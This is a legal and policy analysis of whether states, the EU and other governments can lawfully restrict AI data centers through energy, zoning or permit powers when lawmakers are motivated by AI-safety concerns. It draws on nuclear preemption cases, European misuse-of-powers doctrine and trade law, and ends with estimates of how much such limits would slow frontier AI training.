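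### California's halt to new reactors

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of the reactors' most radioactive waste. Utilities were keeping spent fuel at the reactors in pools built only for short-term storage, and the reactors might have to close if the pools filled up. Two utilities sued, arguing that the state was really worried about radiation.

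The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), usually called PG&E. All nine justices let the halt stand. Justice Byron White's majority opinion first rejected California's broadest argument, that the state could ban new reactors until the federal government satisfied its safety concerns. White wrote that nuclear safety was a federal matter except for limited powers that Congress had given the states, so California needed a reason other than safety.

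California's other reason was economic. It did not want to depend on reactors that might shut down early or become unpredictably expensive for lack of a disposal site. A state assembly committee had written that the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The Court accepted the economic reason as the law's purpose.

The utilities had some evidence that the halt was meant to address safety. It grew out of Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that dealt more openly with safety, and California already had a commission that could reject uneconomic plants one at a time. The Court replied that Proposition 15 had failed, and that the legislature could decide a question for all plants at once if the answer did not vary between them. It declined to look for California's "true motive", partly for the reason it had given in the O'Brien draft-card case.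 It also thought the search would be pointless, because the state could have refused each new reactor on economic grounds anyway.

The utilities also argued that the halt frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. White agreed that Congress had this aim, but said it did not want nuclear power promoted "at all costs". Congress had left states enough power to slow or even stop nuclear development for economic reasons, and only Congress could take that power back. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought a state could also refuse new reactors because of safety fears.

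### Vermont's attempt to close a reactor

Vermont Yankee, a reactor that supplied about a third of Vermont's electricity, had a federal license that ran until March 21, 2012. Its owner, Entergy, wanted to run it for another 20 years. State laws passed in 2005 and 2006 barred the plant from storing newly produced waste or operating after that date without the legislature's approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) renewed the license in 2011, but the legislature never approved.

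Entergy sued and won at trial. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the Atomic Energy Act preempted Vermont's measures.

The judges first checked whether Vermont's stated reasons made sense. The state said it wanted more renewable power and lower costs. But the plant sold its electricity on a regional wholesale market, so Vermont's utilities could already buy cheaper or cleaner power elsewhere. Closing the plant would not have given them more choice. California had a stronger argument in the 1970s, when utilities usually generated their own power and passed the cost to customers who could not buy from anyone else.

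The court then considered what legislators had said. Vermont did not keep full transcripts, so the trial judge had reviewed many hours of audio recordings. In one, a committee chair learned that the state could not regulate radiation safety and answered, "Okay, let's find another word for safety". A member of another committee told a colleague to talk only about economics and aesthetics.

The Second Circuit accepted that many Vermont legislators probably had lawful concerns as well. It noted that the Supreme Court had not explained in PG&E how much weight an unlawful motive must have, but thought Vermont would fail any conceivable test on this record. Vermont's efforts to hide the safety motive further weakened its case. Two weeks after the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway, for economic reasons.

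### The uranium under Coles Hill

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States lies under Coles Hill in Virginia. In 1982 the state imposed a one-year moratorium on mining, and in 1983 it extended the ban until it had a permit system for uranium mines. It never created one, so the ban was still in force when the Supreme Court decided Virginia Uranium v. Warren in 2019.

The federal government does not regulate uranium mining on private land. The NRC's authority starts when a mill grinds the ore and extracts the uranium, and it covers the radioactive waste left over, called tailings. The mining company argued that Virginia had banned mining only because it distrusted federal safety rules for mills and tailings. Virginia accepted that this was its motive for the purposes of its motion to dismiss. The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, but the justices split into three equal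 groups over their reasons (opinions on FindLaw).

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, said that preemption of a whole field usually depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". Virginia had regulated mining, which Congress left to the states. He warned that if judges regularly examined motive, legislators would stop debating openly, companies would demand to question them under oath, and two states could pass the same law and get opposite results. Gorsuch accepted that the Court had examined California's purpose in PG&E, but limited that approach to laws that come close to the core of federal power, such as a ban on building reactors.

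Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought Gorsuch's warnings about motive went further than the case required. She thought courts might sometimes need to examine a state's purpose, but not in this case, because the state had regulated an activity that no federal agency regulates. In her view, a state may regulate an earlier step in a process even if only the federal government may regulate a later one.

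Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, dissented. He wrote that everyone agreed Virginia could regulate the safety of mining, but the question was whether it could use that power to control milling and tailings. He thought an inquiry into purpose was most useful when a law did not mention the federal subject. Without that inquiry, a state could defeat federal policy as long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to put its real purpose in the statute. He cited Utah, which had tried to block a nuclear waste site with laws restricting a county's power to provide it with police and fire services. A federal appeals court had struck those laws down.

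SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, concluded that the ruling did not settle how a state's purpose affects preemption. All three opinions allowed courts to examine motive in at least some cases, but they differed on which ones. A lower court can therefore still follow the Vermont decision when a state closes a reactor, but it has much less reason to do so when a state regulates something that no federal agency covers.

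### What Washington has proposed for AI

No federal statute preempts state AI safety rules as of early December 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress left a similar measure out of that year's defense bill. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

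President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the order itself cannot displace state law because Congress neither passed it nor authorized it as a regulation. Companies must keep obeying a state's AI law unless a court blocks it.

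The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill should not override state laws on child safety, the state's own use of AI, or AI computing and data-center infrastructure. The infrastructure exception does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the White House could still ask Congress to change permit rules for all large construction projects, including data centers.

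Another part of the order gives states that restrict data centers less protection. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noticed that this part has no exemption for data-center laws. A state could therefore keep its moratorium but lose the money. However, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the administration's preemption effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

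The law firm Proskauer reports that on March 20, 2026 the White House published a framework for the bill and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the year. The framework would preempt state laws that regulate AI development but let states use their zoning laws to decide where AI infrastructure goes. Government Technology's *What the New Federal AI Framework Could Mean for States* notes that the framework does not mention environmental protection. The exception covers only zoning, so a water or air permit would have to rely on the state's ordinary powers.

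Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would impose a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The ban would not cover generally applicable laws or rules on how companies offer or use AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to prepare risk plans before release. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

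In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

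### A moratorium whose sponsors fear extinction

Suppose Congress forbids states to regulate the development of AI models but lets them keep their powers over data-center sites, water and electricity. A state then passes a one-year freeze on permits for data centers above 50 MW. A committee warns of a power shortage in its report, but the bill's sponsors spend most of the debate on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. A developer sues, claiming that the freeze is an AI safety law.

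A judge would start with the federal statute's wording. The House draft defines forbidden state laws by what they regulate, whereas the Atomic Energy Act refers to a state law's purpose. The state has the better argument under the House draft, because a freeze on large buildings does not "specifically" regulate how anyone develops a model and would also stop a bank's data center.

Congress could write a law that made a state's motive decisive. The magazine Reason mentions the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent for overriding local zoning. Under that Act, a town can refuse a cell tower because it is ugly, but not because residents fear radio emissions that meet federal limits. If Congress similarly barred states from refusing a data center because of the models a company might train there, a judge would have to decide whether a state's real reason was a power shortage or a fear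 that AI could cause human extinction.

The developer's best precedent under the House wording is National Meat Association v. Harris (2012). Federal law set the rules for slaughterhouses, and California banned them from selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the sales ban because it indirectly regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs. But the Court said state bans on slaughtering horses for meat were different because they kept horses out of slaughterhouses altogether. A data-center freeze is more like the horse bans, since it keeps some training out of the state without regulating how developers do it.

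The developer could also argue that a data center is closer to a reactor than to a uranium mine. The mine at Coles Hill would have been separate from the mill, but a company trains a model inside the data center. This argument would be stronger if a federal agency licensed training sites, because the state would then be blocking something the agency had approved. The NRC licenses reactors, but none of the proposals described above would create a license for data centers.

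The table shows how the reasoning of each group of justices in Virginia Uranium might apply if Congress adopted the House wording and also exempted infrastructure laws. None of the justices was considering AI, so these predictions are rough.

| State law | Gorsuch | Ginsburg | Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on all large data centers, with evidence of a power shortage | Stands | Stands | Probably stands |
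| The same freeze, with danger from AI as the only reason | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably falls |
| Freeze only on data centers that train AI models | Unclear | Unclear | Probably falls |
| Ban on training large models in any data center | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A freeze limited to AI training sites is the hardest to classify because it regulates land use but also singles out the activity that Congress reserved. The March framework would make such a freeze harder to defend. It lets states decide where AI infrastructure goes, and a developer could argue that a statewide ban decides whether to allow that infrastructure at all.

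If a court examined motive, the state in this example would have a stronger case than Vermont. Closing Vermont Yankee would have done little for Vermont's power supply, while a large data center adds heavy demand to the local grid. The committee report would also help, as a similar report helped California. Speeches about extinction would not necessarily outweigh the report, because the Vermont ruling relied on both a long, consistent record of safety concerns and stated reasons that did not hold up.

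The condition for ending a freeze could be better evidence of its purpose than the speeches. New York's pause ends with an environmental study. If a state instead copied the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill and kept its freeze until the government had made AI safe, it would be writing the safety purpose into the law. California's halt on new nuclear plants depended on federal approval of a waste disposal method, but the Supreme Court saw this as an economic condition because the state asked only whether a method existed, not whether it was safe enough.

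State legislators can speak openly about AI safety for now, because no federal statute reserves the subject to the federal government. But a later federal law could displace state laws already in force, and a developer could then quote their 2026 speeches in court. Legislators who hid their reasons to avoid this would repeat Vermont's mistake.

### The Commerce Clause

Developers have another constitutional argument that does not depend on a new federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. Trump's executive order names this as a ground for challenging state AI laws. A developer could argue that a model trained in New York serves customers everywhere, so New York's freeze affects the whole country.

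The Supreme Court weakened this objection in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), when it upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the Court held that effects outside California did not by themselves make the law invalid. A data-center freeze is easier to defend because it regulates only construction inside the state, and a developer can still train a model elsewhere and sell it to New Yorkers.

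The objection would be much stronger if a state favored its own companies, for example by exempting local AI firms from the freeze. Bargaining for special benefits can also lead to a lawsuit. Entergy argued that Vermont was demanding cheap electricity for its residents in return for letting the reactor run, and the trial judge ruled that this violated the Commerce Clause. The Second Circuit reversed that part of the decision, but a state could expect a similar claim if it demanded cheap computing for local businesses in return for a permit.

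## How do European and international courts treat powers used for another purpose?

The European doctrine of misuse of powers began with a dispute over an environmental power. In 1872 France gave the state a monopoly on making matches and required it to compensate the owners of the factories it took over. According to a collection of case summaries from the Académie de Versailles (2017), the responsible minister thought the state owed nothing to owners whose operating authorizations were no longer valid. He therefore asked the prefects, the central government's local representatives, to close those factories under the rules on dangerous and unhealthy workplaces.

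In April 1874 the prefect of the Oise declared that a match factory owned by a Mr. Pariset had not legally existed since 1858. The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, annulled the order in November 1875. It found that the prefect had acted on instructions from the Finance Ministry and for the state's financial benefit, rather than for the interests that the workplace rules protect. On the same day, the court dealt with similar orders against a match factory in Angers, where another prefect had given the owner three days to stop work.

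The judges annulled the order because of the prefect's purpose, even though a prefect acting in good faith might have had grounds to close the factory. They did not decide whether Pariset's authorization had lapsed.

French prefects still have a version of this power. Under rules descended from those in Pariset, they authorize and inspect the generators and other hazardous equipment at large data centers. If a ministry worried about AI told a prefect to shut down a site's generators, and inspectors had found nothing wrong with them, the order would probably fail for the same reason. The order would be more likely to stand if a fuel tank were leaking, because French courts tolerate mixed purposes. In Ville de Sochaux (1971), the Conseil d'Etat let the state take land for a road that suited Peugeot's car factory, since the road also served ordinary traffic.

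### The EU test

Misuse of powers is one of four grounds on which EU courts can annul an EU measure under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Court of Justice set out the test in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990) (Fedesa). A challenger must show, with "objective, relevant and consistent" evidence, that the institution acted exclusively or mainly to achieve a purpose other than the one it stated or to evade a procedure that the treaty prescribes.

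Fedesa concerned a 1988 directive that banned five hormones in livestock farming. The Council had adopted the ban under the treaty's article on agriculture, saying that different national rules were distorting trade and that consumers were anxious about hormones in meat. Drug companies and a trade association argued that the hormones were safe and that the Council's real aim was to reduce beef production. They said a measure with that aim had to be adopted under another article, which required every government's consent.

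The court accepted that officials had considered Europe's meat surpluses while preparing the ban, but said the companies had not shown that reducing them was its main purpose. In any case, the court said, this aim fit within farm policy because the treaty required the Council to stabilize farm markets. The court declined to investigate whether the hormones were safe and left the choice to the Council, because national authorities disagreed about the danger.

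Concern about AI models would be harder to defend as a motive than concern about beef surpluses, because slowing software development is not an aim of EU energy policy. A court could still uphold an energy measure if addressing the concern about AI was not its main purpose.

The companies in Fedesa had sued over British rules that carried out the directive, and the High Court in London asked the European court whether the directive was valid. A data-center developer would probably have to take the same route, because a company can challenge an EU law directly only if the law concerns it individually, which a general rule seldom does. National governments do not have to meet that condition.

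Challengers who claim that a power was used for another purpose seldom win. Bustillo Bolado (2021), who traced the doctrine from France to Europe's international courts, concludes that it is an important achievement of the rule of law but has limited practical effect. One rare success, Giuffrida v. Council (1976), was a staff dispute in which the Council had held a competition for a job solely to appoint a particular official. It is much harder to prove a single hidden purpose behind a law that hundreds of politicians have amended and voted on.

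The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies a similar rule. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. In Merabishvili v. Georgia (2017), about the detention of a former prime minister, the court held that a government with both a proper and an improper purpose violates Article 18 only if the improper one predominates. A developer would struggle to use this rule against a limit on data centers. The Convention lets governments control property in the general interest, and preventing a dangerous AI model would probably count as a general interest even if the national energy statute did not mention it.

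### A market law that did not serve the market

A challenger in the EU can also attack a law's legal basis, the treaty article that authorizes it. Such a challenge can succeed without proof of what lawmakers were thinking.

In 1998 an EU directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty did not allow the EU to harmonize national laws in order to protect health, so lawmakers relied on their power to improve the internal market. Germany sued, and in October 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled the whole directive.

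The judges compared the stated purpose with what the ban did. They accepted that a ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could help trade, because countries with strict rules might otherwise start to keep foreign magazines out. But the directive also banned advertising on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays and in cinemas, which did nothing to help trade. The directive also let governments impose stricter rules of their own, so a magazine that complied with it was not guaranteed access to every country.

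The EU had also argued that different national rules distorted competition. The court agreed that sports events might move to countries that allowed tobacco sponsorship, and that this could justify banning some kinds of sponsorship. But it found the advantage that lenient rules gave advertising agencies too remote to justify a general ban.

The court held that lawmakers' concern for health did not make the directive invalid, and that health may be "a decisive factor" in their choices as long as the law really improves the market. In 2003 the EU adopted a narrower ban that focused on the press, radio, the internet and the sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany challenged that law too, and lost in 2006.

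This could give some encouragement to officials who want to slow AI, because an energy law that really saves energy might be valid even if lawmakers chose some of its details because they worried about AI. But the court relied partly on treaty clauses that make health protection part of the EU's other policies, and the treaties contain no such clause for AI safety. Supporters of the law would have to argue that preventing harms such as an engineered epidemic is a form of health protection.

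### Lavatories, milk and planning conditions in Britain

In the early 1900s, the authorities in Westminster built public lavatories under Parliament Street in London. Steps led down from both sides of the road to a passage ten feet wide, so people could also cross under the road through it. A statute of 1891 allowed lavatories under a road, but no law allowed a pedestrian subway. The London and North-Western Railway, which owned buildings beside the works, argued that the authorities had used the lavatories as an excuse to build a subway.

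In *Mayor and Corporation of Westminster v. London and North-Western Railway Co* (1905), the House of Lords ruled for the council by three votes to one. The chairman of the council's works committee had admitted that the passage to its lavatories was also a pedestrian subway, but he swore that the lavatories were the "primary object", and the trial judge believed him. Lord Macnaghten said that to prove bad faith, the railway had to show that the council built a subway under the pretense of providing lavatories that people did not really need there.

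Lord James dissented because he thought the council had the power to build only one of the two things it had built. By his estimate, the passage was four feet wider than the lavatories required, and the council had used other people's land and ratepayers' money for the extra width. The majority left the size and cost of the works to the council. Under Lord James's approach, a court could examine whether a limit on data centers went further than its stated purpose required.

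Although the council won, the Lords did not order the railway to pay the council's legal costs. The Lord Chancellor explained that the council had originally built on part of the footway by mistake and that its letters to the railway had not been candid.

Some later judges have been stricter about mixed motives. In R v. Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council (1986), an education authority paid for an advertising campaign about government limits on its spending. It could lawfully inform the public but not try to win their support, and it intended to do both. The High Court ruled against it because the improper purpose had materially influenced the decision. A purpose can have that much influence without being the main one, so this test would be harder for officials to pass than the EU's.

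In *Padfield and Others v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), the House of Lords applied similar limits to a minister who refused to act. Dairy farmers in southeast England wanted a higher price for their milk because they were closer to their customers. Most members of the board that set prices represented other regions, so the farmers could not win a vote. They asked the minister to send their complaint to an investigating committee.

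The minister refused to refer the farmers' complaint to the committee. His ministry had explained in a letter that, if the committee supported the farmers, people would expect him to change the prices. The statute put no express limit on his discretion, but Lord Reid wrote that Parliament must have intended him to use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", which judges determine by reading the Act as a whole. After losing the case, the minister referred the complaint and the committee sided with the farmers, but he still declined to change the prices.

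A British minister with a statutory power to save energy could not use it solely to slow AI training, however broadly Parliament had worded the power. But British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for its purpose, so a government with a majority in Parliament could pass a law on AI safety instead.

Planning law has its own rule against ulterior purposes, set out in Newbury District Council v. Secretary of State for the Environment (1981). A company had temporary permission to store synthetic rubber in two wartime aircraft hangars, on condition that it later removed them. The House of Lords held that a planning condition must meet three requirements:

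- It serves a planning purpose and not an ulterior one.
- It fairly and reasonably relates to the development that the authority is permitting.
- It is not so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

The condition on the hangars met the first requirement, because removing ugly buildings is a planning purpose. But it had too little to do with what the company wanted to store in them, so it was invalid.

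The UK Supreme Court applied the same requirements to a promised donation in 2019. According to the judgment on the National Archives website, a company wanted to build a 500 kW wind turbine in western England and offered a local community fund 4 percent of the turnover. The council expressly took the offer into account when it granted permission. The court held that the donation was irrelevant because it was unconnected to the use of the land. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* says the offer was in effect an attempt to buy planning permission. Ashfords' *Supreme Court reinforces the principle that planning permissions cannot be bought* (2019) notes that planners must disregard ulterior purposes even when considering them might bring a greater public good.

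Suppose a council permits a data center on condition that government scientists can test every model trained there. The condition would probably be unlawful, because it is meant to control a product that people could use anywhere. A limit on how long the site runs its diesel generators would serve a planning purpose, since it protects the neighbors' air. Some councillors might also welcome the limit's effect on training, but a challenger would have to show that this motive had improperly influenced the decision.

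Residents' fear of AI is a less certain ground. In Newport County Borough Council v. Secretary of State for Wales (1998), about a chemical waste plant, the Court of Appeal held that public fear can count in a planning decision even if the evidence does not support it. British law gives public fear more weight than the US Supreme Court did after Three Mile Island. But the residents of Newport feared the plant's effects on the surrounding area, while a dangerous AI model threatens the data center's neighbors no more than it threatens anyone else.

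### Disguised restrictions on trade

International trade law deals mainly with one hidden purpose, protecting domestic companies from foreign competition. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now administered by the World Trade Organization (WTO), limits how governments may restrict trade in goods. Article XX exempts measures necessary to protect human life or health and measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. A government that relies on an exception must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

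The WTO's Appellate Body applied these conditions to an American clean-air rule in US–Gasoline (1996). US refiners could measure improvements in their gasoline against their own past production, while foreign refiners had to meet a fixed standard. The Appellate Body accepted that the rule helped conserve clean air, but the United States lost because it could not justify treating foreign refiners worse.

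China lost a similar case in 2014. It had limited exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and said the limits were for conservation. A WTO panel found that the quotas were designed to serve industrial policy, because they reserved supplies for Chinese manufacturers instead of restricting domestic and foreign users alike.

An energy rule would be a disguised restriction if its real aim was to protect local companies, but not merely because officials secretly hoped it would slow AI training. The EU could be accused of protectionism because most leading Western AI developers are American. If it exempted European developers from a limit, the United States could bring a complaint. The dispute would probably also involve the WTO's agreement on services, which has a similar clause on disguised restrictions but no exception for conserving resources. Only governments can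 bring these cases, so a developer would first have to persuade its own government.

The International Court of Justice looked at a stated purpose more directly in Whaling in the Antarctic (2014). A 1946 treaty lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Australia argued that Japan was using its permits to continue commercial whaling. The court considered whether the program's design was reasonable for the research aims Japan had stated. It declined to examine the motives of individual officials, and it accepted that selling the meat did not by itself make the program unscientific.

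Japan failed that test. It had set its catch targets without seriously considering methods that did not kill whales, and the court found little scientific output from a program that had killed about 3,600 minke whales. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. As in the tobacco ruling, a court using this approach can reject a stated purpose without examining internal emails.

### Two investors and their permits

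Many treaties let foreign companies claim compensation from a government before an international tribunal. Tecmed, a Spanish company, used one to bring a claim over a hazardous waste landfill it had bought near Hermosillo in northern Mexico. In 1998 Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's operating permit and ordered the site to close, citing breaches of the permit such as storing waste there for later transfer to other sites.

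In Tecmed v. Mexico (2003), the tribunal found that Tecmed's breaches of its landfill permit had not seriously endangered health or the environment. Mexico's environmental agency had refused to renew the permit mainly because of political pressure from residents who did not want a landfill so close to the city. The tribunal considered this pressure too weak to justify taking away the investment's whole value. It held that Mexico had expropriated the landfill and treated the company unfairly, and it awarded Tecmed about $5.5 million plus interest, compared with the roughly $52 million the company had asked for.

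In Bilcon v. Canada (2015), officials were open about their reason for refusing a project. An American family business wanted to open a quarry and a shipping terminal on Digby Neck, a rural peninsula in Nova Scotia. An environmental assessment panel recommended refusal, mainly because the project conflicted with the community's "core values", and the governments of Nova Scotia and Canada followed its advice.

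The tribunal ruled for the company by two votes to one. Canadian law required the panel to identify the project's likely significant environmental effects and consider whether mitigation could reduce them, and the majority found that it had not done this properly. Officials had also encouraged the company to invest without giving it fair warning that core values might decide the matter. In 2019 the tribunal awarded $7 million of the more than $400 million the investors had claimed.

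Donald McRae, who dissented, thought Canadian courts should decide whether the panel had broken Canadian law. He also warned that the ruling would discourage panels from giving weight to local communities' views.

Bilcon shows that a government can be liable when an official acts for an unauthorized reason, even if the official is open about it. A similar problem would arise if a statute covered only environmental effects and a panel used it to reject a data center because of the danger from AI models. The legislature could prevent this by adding AI safety to the statute first.

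Neither tribunal ordered a government to issue a permit, and their awards do not bind later tribunals. A developer also needs a suitable treaty. The United States has investment treaties with Poland, Romania and several other EU members in central and eastern Europe, but not with Ireland. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 no longer lets US investors bring new claims of this kind against Canada.

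### An energy limit that slows training

Suppose the EU does not want data-center operators to use the electricity they save to run more chips, as an ordinary efficiency standard would let them. It instead limits each existing large data center to the power its current computers would need with efficient cooling, and adopts this rule under its treaty power to promote energy efficiency.

Take the 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.6, where 62.5 MW reaches the computers. If the EU bases the limit on a PUE of 1.2, the site may draw:

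62.5 MW × 1.2 = 75 MW

If the operator improves the cooling to a PUE of 1.2, it can keep all its computers running. If it changes nothing, it has to reduce the power for computers:

75 MW ÷ 1.6 = 46.9 MW

The limit therefore holds the computers to 62.5 MW, 25 percent less than the 83.3 MW they could draw under an ordinary standard. It also saves 25 MW of electricity, or 219 GWh over a year of constant use.

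The published impact assessment discusses only electricity. Leaked emails then show that some European Commission officials preferred this limit to an ordinary standard because it would slow AI training.

A claim of misuse of powers would probably fail. The limit saves a lot of energy, as it was stated to do, and the emails do not show that its main purpose was to slow AI. The Commission proposed the law, but the European Parliament and the Council adopted it, so the emails are weak evidence of why most lawmakers voted for it. A developer would also struggle to show that anyone evaded a procedure, because the AI Act rests mainly on the internal-market article, and lawmakers normally follow the same procedure under that article as under the energy article.

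A court would probably accept the legal basis as well, because every part of the limit reduces electricity use. If the rule also required operators to report dangerous model behavior, that requirement would resemble the ban on ashtray advertising, because it would not improve energy efficiency.

Developers would do better to argue that the limit is disproportionate. Under Fedesa, lawmakers must choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. A developer would argue that an ordinary standard would make cooling just as efficient without limiting the computers. The EU would reply that such a standard would not save the 25 MW. The court gives lawmakers wide discretion in matters like this and would probably accept that reply, unless the impact assessment showed that the electricity was not worth saving.

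The Commission would be in a weaker position if it imposed the limit by itself through a delegated regulation. The energy directive lets it set reporting rules for data centers but not limit their electricity use, and the emails would then come from the institution that made the decision.

The table compares how the same limit might fare in other legal systems. For France and Britain, the assumption is that a national official imposed the limit under a statute on saving energy. For investment treaties, the assumption is that a treaty covers the developer.

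| Legal system | What the judges examine | Likely result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Whether the official pursued a purpose the statute allows | The limit stands | Instructions show that saving energy played no part |
| EU, misuse of powers | The exclusive or main purpose | The limit stands | Lawmakers' own records show that slowing AI was the main aim |
| EU, legal basis | Whether the law does what its treaty article allows | The limit stands | Important parts of the law save no energy |
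| Britain | The purpose of the statute, and how much an improper purpose influenced the decision | Uncertain | The minister never saw the emails, or would have chosen the limit anyway |
| WTO | Discrimination and hidden protectionism | The limit stands | European developers are exempt |
| Investment treaties | Fairness, proportionality and the loss to the investor | No compensation | Officials use the limit to close one foreign company's site |

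Britain is the hardest case because the emails suggest that concern about AI affected the choice between two measures. The minister could argue under the Westminster ruling that saving energy was the primary object. But a judge applying the education authority ruling might find that concern about AI materially influenced the choice, and cancel the limit even though it saved energy.

Under the census ruling, a US court would probably let a federal agency's limit stand too. The United States and the EU differ more on legislation. US courts seldom question a statute's purpose, but the European Court of Justice can annul an EU law that does not serve the purpose of the treaty article it is based on, because the EU has only the powers its member states have given it. EU lawmakers who want to restrict training for AI safety reasons therefore need a treaty article that covers that purpose, even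 if they state it openly.

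## Would these tools slow frontier training?

A data-center rule can survive every court challenge and still barely slow frontier training. Its effect depends on how much computing capacity the few companies that train the largest models lose, and how quickly they can replace it. Opponents have disrupted many projects, but the published counts are mostly of projects and dollars, which are poor measures of lost computing capacity.

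### What local opposition has stopped

The best-known count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter.

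"Blocked or delayed" covers different outcomes. The group's first report, from 2025, counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so blocked projects made up less than a third of the value. The totals also don't show how many developers moved their projects elsewhere. Apple cancelled its data center at Athenry, while the developer in Tucson kept its project and changed the cooling. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* mentions a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis.

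A local refusal may not even stop the original project. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000 people, voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and got a settlement that let them build, according to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026). They think opponents succeed most often against speculative, early-stage projects that were unlikely to be built anyway, and that well-funded projects usually get through. If so, the dollar totals overstate what opposition has changed.

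The average project in the first-quarter count was worth about $1.7 billion, less than a tenth of what xAI plans to spend in Southaven. Most of the projects were therefore probably much smaller than a frontier training campus, though a few could have been very large.

Estimates of lost capacity are rarer. The blog Live in the Future reports that the research firm Bernstein classified 38,000 MW of planned North American capacity as "stranded" by opposition, zoning disputes and regulation. The blog compares this with roughly 15,000 MW at all operating US data centers, a ratio of 2.5. The 15,000 MW figure looks too low, because Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176,000 GWh in 2023, an average of about 20,000 MW. Much of the stranded capacity may also have existed only in applications, like many of the requests to connect to New York's grid.

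Projects can also fail for lack of money. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. AI stocks were already falling before the November elections. A developer that has lost its financing may blame local opposition instead, and a count based on public disputes could then attribute the failure to the wrong cause.

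### Five to ten hours

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban in a single state would probably set AI progress back by only 5 to 10 hours. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about AI risk but disputes many claims about data centers' environmental harm, cites the estimate in a blog post. Masley states one of its assumptions, that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, but does not show the arithmetic.

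A year has 8,760 hours, so a delay of 5 to 10 hours means losing about 0.06 to 0.11 percent of a year's progress. One simple way to get there is:

delay = length of the loss × share of computing lost × sensitivity of progress

Sensitivity here means how much progress slows for each percent of computing lost. Suppose the ban leaves AI developers with 1 percent less computing for a year, and progress slows by only a tenth as much, because better algorithms and data matter too:

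8,760 hours × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8.8 hours

Other combinations give the same result, including a 0.1 percent loss that slows progress by the same percentage. The table shows how much the result changes with the inputs.

| Computing lost for a year | Progress slows a tenth as much | Progress slows half as much | Progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 hours | 44 hours | 88 hours |
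| 10 percent | 4 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| 38 percent | 14 days | 68 days | 137 days |

The last row is a rough guess at the effect of a national halt. If the world's AI computing would otherwise double in a year, and three-quarters of the added computing would be in the United States, a halt would reduce the year-end total by about 38 percent.

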